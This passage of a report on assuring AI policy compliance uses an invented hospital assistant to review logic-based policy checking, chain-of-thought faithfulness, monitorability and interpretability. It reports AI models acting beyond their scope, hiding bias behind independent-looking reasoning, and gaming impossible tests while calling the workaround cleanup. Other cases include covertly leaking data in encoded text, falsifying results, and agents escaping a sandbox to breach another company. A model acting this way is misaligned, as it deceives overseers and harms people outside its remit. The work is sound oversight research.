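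*not* show(*x*, *p*) ⇔ (*not* treating(*x*, *p*) ∨ sealed(*p*)) ∧ (*not* clinical(*x*) ∨ *not* confirmedEmergency(*p*))

The refusal therefore has two branches. The radiologist isn't treating Mr Okafor, and the data contain no confirmed emergency for him. The second branch supplies the "exceptions considered" part of the explanation, so nobody has to remember to add it.

s(CASP) keeps its trees short by giving one sufficient reason for each rule that fails. This can mislead the person who gets the refusal. Suppose a patient's record is sealed and the radiologist has no open task for that patient. The tree reports only the missing task, so she gets the surgeon to open one, asks again, and receives a second refusal because of the seal. Arias and colleagues note that producing every possible justification takes extra search and time, and they think it should be optional. For refusals that staff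 will try to fix, the hospital should probably accept the delay, provided that the person may know about the seal.

A proof also contains only what is in the rules, so it won't include the clause's wording or version unless someone attaches them to each rule. If somebody wrote the template for "treating" when the hospital still used the rota, the radiologist may read that she isn't on the rota, even though that was not the reason for the decision.

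### Where translation into logic goes wrong

Most policies are written in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into rules before a program can apply them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which uses language models to translate policies into rules and then checks a chatbot's answers against those rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works.

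The service first turns the policy document into a list of variables and logical rules, which the customer can inspect, test and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion that use the same variables. A solver then works out whether the conclusion follows.

An and colleagues describe a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but doing so lowers the discount to 25%. Tax adds 10% to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can visit in the low season, and it says no.

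Without credits, the chatbot is right:

($37.50 × 0.60 + $10) × 1.10 = $35.75

With $15 of credits, the fee before tax rises to $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. But the credits cost only $9, and the remaining $23.125 is in cash:

($9 + $23.125) × 1.10 = $35.34

She can get in with six cents to spare. The service reported that the chatbot's answer didn't follow from the policy and gave both scenarios. Two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the wrong answer.

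With *M* for the policy's rules, *P* for the premises and *C* for the conclusion, these are the service's main verdicts, with invented answers from the hospital assistant:

| Verdict | Meaning | Answer from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | *M* and *P* imply *C* | "You have no open task for him and there is no confirmed emergency, so I can't show you the record" |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* rule out *C* | "You have no open task for him and there is no confirmed emergency, but here is the record" |
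| Satisfiable | *C* may be true or false | "You have no open task for him, so I can't show you the record" |
| Impossible | *P* contradicts *M* | "This task belongs to two episodes of care" |
| Translation ambiguous | The language models translate the answer differently | "He's one of your patients" |

The "satisfiable" answer fails because it leaves out the emergency exception. The service can therefore detect an incomplete explanation as well as a wrong decision.

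AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). An and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, evaluate the service mainly by its "soundness", which is 100% minus the share of all decisions in which it wrongly approved an answer. A service that never approved anything would score 100%, so the score is easier to interpret alongside precision (the share of approved answers that were correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that were approved). The following are AWS's own results on one benchmark.

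| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| AWS service, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

In its strictest setting, the service approved 179 answers, and 10 of them were wrong. It failed to approve about 85% of the correct answers, so its accuracy was only 42.4%. A bank might accept this if a wrong approval could lead to a lawsuit, but in the hospital, failing to approve a correct answer could delay treatment. The language model used as a judge approved many more correct answers with only slightly lower precision, but it doesn't produce a proof that an auditor can check.

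The solver's logic is very unlikely to have caused the ten wrong approvals. Mistakes are much more likely to enter during translation, which happens once for the policy and again for every answer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three ways a language model can mistranslate a policy: omitting a clause, adding a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstating a condition. In the hospital, the model might drop the rule about seals, invent a limit to working hours, or translate "a second member of clinical staff" as any second person. The last mistake would let a visitor confirm an emergency, and the solver's proof would still be valid.

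There are several ways to look for such mistakes. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a "fidelity report" that links each rule and variable to statements in the source document. These links also identify the clause to cite in an explanation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tested this on two Texas legal codes. A mismatch reveals an error, but a match is weaker evidence, because the model could translate "treating" as "on the rota" both times and produce two matching versions that are both wrong.

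People also need to understand what the finished rules allow. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain access-control policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. Their tool formally derives a description of the requests a policy allows, then has a language model simplify it. The tool discards the simplified version if it differs too much from the formal one. In their user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest policy-change sub-task from 39% to 93%.

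Even a faithful translation covers only what its variables describe. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may mark this as valid. Customers have to find such gaps themselves. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS announces tools that reduce the manual work, but acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer defines the policy.

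### Letting a language model apply the policy

Alternatively, a language model can apply the policy itself and state its reasons. OpenAI introduced an influential version of this approach, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model received a request along with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification, and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also had the specification, judged the results. OpenAI used the best ones as training examples but removed the specification from them, so the model had to learn to recall the rules without being given them. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers. At this stage it gave the judge model only the answers, to avoid training the first model to write reasoning that merely looked good.

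In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used the same method to teach models a short specification against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from the user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%, though some of the drop may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

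A model that has learned its policy in training can cite a rule without being given the text. But it can't reliably identify which version it is applying, and the hospital would need to retrain it whenever a clause changed. The method therefore suits a developer's own lasting principles better than a ward rule that managers might reword next month.

When rules change often, a model can read the policy at run time. OpenAI released two such models so that developers could supply their own policies for classifying messages (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Both are versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, further trained to reason from a given policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model reads several policies at once and must classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did this for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller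 one for 43.6%. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, scored 43.2% with reasoning switched on, and the larger gpt-oss model scored 32.5% without the extra training. An internal OpenAI model scored highest, at 52.2%.

These scores understate how accurate the models are on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Still, OpenAI accepts that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better than either model, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. It uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model should examine.

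The written reasoning is also unreliable as an explanation. OpenAI deliberately didn't train the gpt-oss-safeguard models to produce a particular kind of reasoning, and warns that their reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. Such an assistant could refuse the radiologist by citing a clause the hospital never wrote.

*AdaGuard* (2026) describes an attempt to make the reasoning more orderly. To produce training material, one language model writes a separate block of reasoning for every policy, explaining what the policy means and how it applies to the text, then giving a verdict. A second model checks that the first hasn't skipped a policy, merged two of them, or brought in outside criteria. This would give an auditor a reason for each rule. But each block has to be written without regard to the other policies, so there must be another way to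 decide which verdict takes precedence when two rules conflict, as the hospital's record rule and its seals can.

The order of the policies can also matter. *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of DynaGuard, a fast model that reads policies but doesn't write out its reasoning, varied by up to 7.4 percentage points when only their order changed. A logic program would normally give the same decision whatever the order of its rules.

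Software can check some of what a model writes. The hospital could use it to confirm that a clause the assistant quotes appears in the current version of the rule, and that the task closed when the assistant says it did. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) goes further by translating each step of a model's reasoning into logic, identifying the premises it depends on and checking whether it follows. The translation again carries a risk of error, and the check can't establish that the stated reasons produced the decision.

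### A numerical limit and a vague term

Suppose the hospital adds a clause, also invented, that lets staff reopen a patient's record for 72 hours after they sign off a task. The radiologist can now answer the surgeon's question the next morning. But her request on 12 June comes 168 hours after she signed off the scan, so the assistant still refuses it. A program can apply the rule by comparing 168 with 72, and it will do so the same way every time. Its explanation contains two times and a limit, which anyone can check.

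A language model would probably get this right too, but it becomes less reliable as the calculations multiply. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, compared the two approaches on airline baggage fees, income tax, US basketball transfers and workplace conduct. For the logical approach, Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy into an answer set program once. For every query, another language model extracted the facts without seeing the policy, and a solver reached the decision. In the comparison, the same language model received the policy and the query together and answered directly. These are the results with gpt-oss-120b:

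| Task | Language model decides | Solver decides |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 38% | 100% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% |
| Basketball transfers | 25% | 48% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% |

Nair and colleagues also reworded each query in six ways, for example by adding a distraction or a frustrated tone. On baggage fees, the language model's accuracy fell to 27%, while the solver's was still 98%.

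The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models. On the three numerical tasks, their answers averaged between 28 and 63 tokens (a token is roughly a short word), which left little room to show working. A newer model that reasoned at length might do much better. The logical approach also had failures, scoring exactly 31% on income tax with all four language models that Nair and colleagues tried. The models differed but the translated tax rules were the same, so the translation is the most likely cause, and they acknowledge that some of their programs have gaps.

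Rules about numbers can also be vague. For 94 of the 300 baggage queries, the solver found two or three permissible answers because the policy didn't specify which of a passenger's bags was free. Nair and colleagues had the program choose the cheapest answer. A good explanation for the passenger would include that choice, since it isn't in the airline's policy.

The solver added nothing on workplace conduct. The rules were simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and the hard part was deciding whether a situation broke them. The language model had to make that judgement when it extracted the facts, so the solver could only repeat it.

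The hospital would have the same trouble with "emergency". Suppose a junior doctor types, "he's gone grey and clammy, I need his allergies now." She hasn't used the word "emergency", so it is unclear whether she has declared one. In the logical approach, a language model fills in the fact "declared: yes" or "declared: no", and the solver reasons from that. The proof shows what follows from the fact but not why the model chose it, which is the decision that matters here. A language model that applies the clause directly can at least write that grey, clammy skin suggests shock and that the doctor is asking for urgent help, but it might decide differently if she phrased the message another way.

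Some systems show more of this judgement while keeping the formal rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a language model answer true-or-false questions about a document and give the passages that support each answer. *PL-Guard* (2026) uses ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. A system could in principle use this to record a declaration as likely instead of certain, but the hospital would then have to choose the minimum probability it would accept.

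The hospital should use a rule to check the 72-hour limit and print the proof. The explanation should also quote the junior doctor's message and include the assistant's interpretation of it, so that the duty manager can disagree. The doctor shouldn't have to wait for that review, so the assistant can ask her, "Are you declaring an emergency?" The rule can then use her yes or no as a fact.

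## How much an explanation proves about the system

The invented hospital's assistant refuses to show Mr Okafor's record to the radiologist and cites the record rule, which is the clause that governs her request. To conclude in the assurance case that the assistant followed this clause, we also need the premise that its explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision.

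Suppose the assistant has learned to refuse people who sound hesitant. (This example and all the hospital's figures below are invented.) The radiologist types, "Sorry to be a nuisance, could I possibly see Mr Okafor's notes again?" Her tone triggers a refusal, and the assistant then gives the usual reason for one, that she has no open task. Her task is closed, so the decision, the clause and the facts are all correct, and nobody reading the explanation could find anything wrong with it. Next, a locum with no role in Mr Okafor's care asks briskly and gets the record, along with a note that also cites the right clause, saying that staff treating a patient may see it.

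Something similar has happened in tests of a real model. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether it would attack out-of-scope targets in simulated cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a subset of runs more likely to lead the model out of scope, its written reasoning addressed the scope every time, but the model often attacked out-of-scope targets anyway.

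### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an explanation supports the claim that the system complied:

likelihood ratio = P(explanation | the system complied) / P(explanation | the system did not comply)

A ratio of 1 means that the explanation is equally likely either way, so reading it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Every run in AISI's subset considered the scope, so doing so had a ratio of 1.

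Multiplying the odds before reading the explanation by the ratio gives the odds after reading it. Before reading the explanation, the hospital is 90% confident that a particular decision complied with the rule, which is odds of 9 to 1. The assistant cites the correct clause in 99% of its compliant decisions and 60% of its non-compliant ones. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.60 = 1.65, so the odds become 14.85 to 1 and confidence rises to about 94%. If the assistant cited the correct clause in only 5% of its non-compliant decisions, the ratio would be 19.8, the odds would be 178 to 1, and confidence would exceed 99%.

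| Non-compliant decisions with a correct citation | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a correct citation | Confidence after a wrong or missing citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 1.65 | 94% | 18% |
| 5% | 19.8 | 99.4% | 9% |

A correct explanation can be weak evidence of compliance even when a wrong or missing one would be strong evidence of a fault. With the 60% figure, a correct citation barely raises confidence. A wrong or missing citation is 40 times more likely if the assistant broke the rule than if it followed it, so confidence drops sharply, as the last column shows.

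The hospital has to estimate these percentages from decisions it already knows to be wrong, and it won't have many. Its test of 2,000 unauthorised requests produced 20 wrongful agreements. If 12 of those came with a correct citation, the best estimate is 60%, but at 95% confidence the true figure could be from 36% to 81%, which puts the ratio between 1.2 and 2.7. If only 1 of the 20 came with a correct citation, the true figure could still be as high as 25%, and the ratio as low as 4. Asking the assistant to explain the same decision again doesn't justify multiplying by 1.65 a second time, because whatever produced one misleading citation will probably produce another.

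*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) sets out a more general version of the problem. Let *X* be the request, *Z* the model's written reasoning, *O* its output and *Y* the property somebody wants to detect, such as a breach of the rule. In this set-up, *Y* depends only on the request and the output. The reasoning can therefore reveal something about *Y* only through what it reveals about the output:

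I(*Z*; *Y* | *X*) ≤ I(*Z*; *O* | *X*)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another when the request is already known. If the right-hand side is zero, any given reasoning is equally likely with every output. All the likelihood ratios are then 1, and even an ideal reader could do no better than guess the output from the request alone. A positive value is necessary for the reasoning to help a reader predict the output, but it is not sufficient, because real readers miss clues that an ideal one would use.

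### Planting hints and editing the reasoning

Most research on faithfulness in language models concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Users may see only a summary of this reasoning or none of it, so the explanation they get can differ from it. The chain of thought is still the obvious place to look for what influenced an answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by asking a question twice, once with a hint about the answer and once without. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes how Anthropic's researchers ran this test on two models in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1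 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and left out the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava disputed this way of measuring faithfulness in July 2026. A hint can shape the steps of the reasoning without being named in it. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The objection is fair if the question is whether the reasoning had any real connection to the answer. It offers less support for an assurance case, because an auditor who doesn't know about the hint is unlikely to spot its influence on the steps.

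Later tests use a wider range of influences. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) includes hints on hard science questions, instructions that give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, remembered facts about the user that could sway a recommendation, and suggestions that push it towards a mistaken moral judgement. A second model then reads the reasoning without the final answer and judges whether the influence shows in it.

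The hospital could run its own version by adding "Dr Shah said it's fine" to requests from staff who aren't treating the patient. If the assistant then shows a record it had refused to show before, and explains that the nurse has an open task, the explanation is unfaithful because the mention of Dr Shah changed the decision.

Testers can also edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If they change "she has no open task" to "she has an open task", an assistant that relies on its reasoning should show the record. If it still refuses, that sentence probably had little effect on the decision.

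The most drastic edit is to remove the reasoning altogether. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, the model could still do far more than its predecessors, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room for written working. AISI's tests suggested that the length of task it could manage this way had grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer this setting to users, but the result matters even when the reasoning is on, because a model that can reach its answer without the text may be writing the text to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

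A model's written reasoning can mislead a reader even when the answer depends on it, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They distinguish four levels of necessity, and in experiments on hard prediction tasks they found failures at each of the three lowest. In the hospital, for example, the assistant might need to write out that 168 hours is more than 72 to apply the time limit correctly, so deleting that line would change its answer. But it could also give more weight to a consultant's word than a nurse's about when a task was signed off, and never write that down.

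### How well a monitor catches misbehaviour

Monitorability is a more practical standard. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The system's reasoning can omit a great deal and still meet this standard, as long as it reveals the misbehaviour. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out.

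In OpenAI's tests of Astra, the model did a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what it had done. In some tests, OpenAI planted an influence, as described above. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps the model had taken on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether its output had some property, such as containing code that games a test instead of solving the problem. The monitor saw the reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. OpenAI then compared the monitor's answers with known labels.

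The score, called g-mean², is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good behaviour it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The same two shares determine the likelihood ratio. If a monitor catches 80% of breaches and clears 90% of compliant decisions, its score is 0.72, and a clean verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 in favour of compliance.

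OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in Astra, a 2026 model. Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes none or almost none. The gap mostly disappeared when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but it persisted in a few tests. Astra also showed the hospital's problem with the hesitant radiologist. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted its answers, while its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale".

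In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Astra also tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol had more openly described bypassing the restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor can miss a breach described in bland language whether or not the model intended to hide it.

Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the health questions, this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the patient's opinion even though its reasoning didn't. The gain was less reassuring in a test where both models covertly leaked the same confidential figures. Astra scored better there because it hid the figures in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Anyone who cites a monitorability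 score in an assurance case should find out what produced it.

More text doesn't always help the monitor, either. AISI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations in GPT-6 Astra's records from a security simulation. According to Exame, it missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. If it cleared 95% of harmless records both times (an assumed figure), it was 5 times as likely to clear a harmless record as a violation when it saw only the actions, but less than twice as likely when it also saw the reasoning. OpenAI's published account didn't include the number of records or explain the drop, so this single comparison may not generalise. But it is consistent with other research reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026). AISI suspects that related models may share blind spots, which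 is a good reason for the hospital not to use one copy of its assistant to check another.

A model's reasoning is even weaker evidence if the model can write whatever it is told to write there. Researchers measure this "controllability" by giving the model instructions about its reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. In March 2026, OpenAI reported low scores in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instructions in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

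That reassurance lasted about six months. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, OpenAI reported these scores in September:

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The March study had found that reinforcement learning made a model's reasoning harder to control, but Astra's became easier to control during that training. OpenAI is still investigating why.

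A model that can disguise its reasoning when asked won't necessarily do so unasked. In the twelve models that *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared, the relation between controllability and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also calls controllability and the ability to work without written reasoning "imperfect proxies", but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A likelihood ratio that a hospital measures on one version of a model could therefore be far too favourable for the next.

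### Why training on the reasoning weakens it

Suppose the hospital's developers notice that the assistant sometimes writes "she sounds unsure, so I'll refuse", and they add a penalty for reasoning like that. The assistant could stop judging people by their tone, or it could keep doing so and stop writing it down. Either would avoid the penalty, and the second may be the smaller change. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalising particular content pressures models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

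The penalty makes the explanations of bad decisions resemble those of good ones. The share of non-compliant decisions with a respectable explanation might rise from 5% to 60%, which would lower the likelihood ratio from 19.8 to 1.65. Rewarding good explanations has the same drawback. If the assistant earned points for every correct citation, it would soon cite the record rule every time, and the citation would no longer be evidence that a decision was compliant.

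Developers therefore try to hide the model's reasoning from the grader during training, as OpenAI did in the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. With Astra, OpenAI is "fairly confident" that the grading put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, but monitorability still fell. An assurance case can't treat this practice as a guarantee that the reasoning will stay monitorable.

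*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other possible causes. The reasoning can accidentally affect the grading. Even when it doesn't, one model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for the answer can also change how it reasons. The paper's own research adds another possible cause, which is rewards that don't match what the developers wanted.

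Keeping the reasoning out of training also has a drawback, because rewarding sound reasoning steps, a method called process supervision, might produce a safer model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in an issue brief that process supervision could turn out to be the better choice even if it makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The hospital's developers would have to decide whether to use the reasoning to improve the assistant or to check it, because they can't count on doing both.

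Davies and Bearman's framework sets out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. An assurance case that relies on reading a system's reasoning can use them as a list of claims to support.

| Condition | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex tasks | The model does the work internally without writing it out |
| People can read it | The language drifts or becomes compressed |
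| It reflects the actual computation | The model rationalises a decision afterwards |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak |
| It adds something to monitoring actions alone | The text is too thin to help |

Davies and Bearman don't claim that the list is complete, so the side-claim that these conditions are enough needs its own support. Outsiders would also struggle to check most of the conditions. In an audit of public disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, no company reported on all five, although each condition appeared in at least one company's disclosures. A hospital that buys its model from one of these companies may have to leave parts of the argument unsupported.

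### Arguing that a system is interpretable

Assurance researchers were working on this problem before models wrote out their reasoning. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a GSN template for the claim that a model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". Whoever writes the case has to specify the model, the context and the kind of interpretability, then support the claim with three lines of argument.

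An explanation method must provide the right kind of explanation and be faithful enough to how the model works. The explanation must also reach the right people, at the right time and in a place where they can use it. A diagnostic system may need to give the clinician an explanation for every prediction, while a self-driving car may need to provide one only after an incident. Finally, the explanation must be in a format its readers can understand, or it is useless to them even if it is faithful.

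Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease. One neural network turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians also identify tissues before they make a diagnosis, so they can inspect the map and follow the system's overall logic. The explanation is faithful at that level because the second network works from the map. They acknowledge that neither network has been interpreted. If the map is right but the diagnosis is wrong, a clinician can tell that the second network made the error, but not why.

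The hospital can copy this design by having a solver apply the record rule and print its proof. The proof serves the same purpose as the tissue map because it shows the steps that produced the decision. If the decision is wrong, a rule or fact in the proof must be wrong. The language model that extracts the facts remains as opaque as DeepMind's networks.

Other methods explain a model from the outside by approximating it or ranking the inputs that mattered. Ward and Habli warn that these explanations can mislead people even when they match the model's outputs closely. They may not capture what causes a decision, and a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation. Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same model equally well. An explanation must therefore be faithful to the model as well as satisfy the clinicians, and the pattern requires evidence of both.

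Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, applied explanations to a model that advises on when to wean patients off mechanical ventilation. As often happens in machine learning, there was no full specification to test the model against, because patients differ and clinicians disagree about the best strategy. Explanations partly make up for this by letting clinicians check whether the predictions depend on valid clinical factors and are consistent with existing medical knowledge. For example, a doctor would see at once that something was wrong if a prediction depended mainly on the patient's bed number. The researchers included the results in a safety argument as evidence about the model.

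Jia and colleagues concluded that explanations were valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". Explainability is only one of six aspects of a system that they consider when describing safety, along with performance, data management, robustness, the human-machine interface and other safety controls. A model can rely on all the right measurements and still weigh them badly, or change its advice when one reading shifts slightly. A tired doctor can misread good advice because of how the screen presents it. Explanations added after the fact are also less accurate than a model people can understand directly, so they would choose the understandable model whenever it performs about as well.

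### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the internal values it computes while it works, instead of relying on what it writes. A probe is a small classifier that detects a pattern in these activations. The hospital's developers could train one on requests from people with open and closed tasks, then check whether it can distinguish the two using only the activations.

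A successful probe would show that the information is present in the network, but the assistant might not use it. To find out, the developers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the decision changes, much as testers edit a line of the reasoning. The probe would also make mistakes, so the developers would have to measure its own likelihood ratio, and do so again whenever the model changed.

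Developers already use probes. They are the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can review the full record before a person gets involved. When OpenAI replayed the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

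This result is encouraging, but it covers all the layers together on an incident OpenAI already knew about, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed. The Astra system card still listed activation monitoring among the alternatives OpenAI was investigating. For now, a probe is better suited to raising alarms than to supporting the claim that a system follows a policy.

### What explanations are still good for

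The hospital still has reason to use explanations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that every known method of overseeing AI lets some misbehaviour through, and they recommend monitoring the reasoning alongside other methods. The Hugging Face incident supports this recommendation. Davies and Bearman note that, according to OpenAI, its monitoring of the reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

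An explanation can expose a fault without being faithful. The closing time in the assistant's explanation can show that the referral system has missed a new task, even if something else made the assistant refuse the radiologist.

Explanations can also help testers decide what to test. The remark "she sounds unsure" in the reasoning might accurately explain the refusal, or it might be a stray comment. Either way, it gives testers a reason to run more of the tests that change only the tone of a request.

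A passage of reasoning can also cast doubt on other evidence in the case. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting included signs that the model recognised it was being tested. OpenAI reports that, partly for this reason, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

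The hospital's assurance case depends on the side-claim that the live assistant behaves as the test copy did with made-up patients. If the test copy's reasoning includes "these patient names look invented", that is a defeater for the side-claim, and the hospital has to answer it before relying on the test results.

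## Evidence from testing, analysis and operation

The invented hospital can't establish compliance from what its assistant writes about its own decisions, so it also needs evidence of what the assistant does. (All the hospital's figures are invented.) Different types of evidence suit different claims.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-adherence tests | The assistant follows the record rule on ordinary requests, at a stated rate | Requests unlike those in the test |
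| Adversarial tests | Skilled attackers with a stated amount of time didn't get a record | An attack nobody tried |
| Formal verification of surrounding software | The conventional program never releases a record without an open task or a confirmed emergency in the data | Errors in the data |
| Data and training records | The test requests weren't among the training examples | How the assistant behaves |
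| Expert review | The rule and its definitions suit patients and clinicians | Problems the experts overlook |
| Monitoring in use | The assistant still follows the rule with today's staff and requests | Breaches nobody detects |

Each row needs a side-claim to connect the evidence to the claim. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for leaving this out. The companies publish tests of dangerous capabilities to show that their models aren't too dangerous, but they usually don't explain why the results indicate safety.

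### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for collecting evidence while developers build a machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages and provides GSN patterns for the argument. Its example is the part of a self-driving car that detects stop signs.

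In Stage 1, scoping, engineers establish what the component has to do in its system and surroundings. They consider how often a careful human driver misses a sign and how much distance the car needs to brake. They require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, to place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second (an assumed rate), that last limit would allow a false sign about every three seconds, so it is safe only if the car ignores isolated detections. This stage produces descriptions of the system and its environment, and the safety requirements assigned to the component.

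In stage 2, requirements, the engineers translate these demands into measures that suit a trained model. They require a mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, of at least 0.90 at every listed level of rain, fog, glare and sign damage. Because a combined score can hide a weakness in one of its parts, they must also show, through expert reviews or simulations, that 0.90 is enough to meet all three original requirements.

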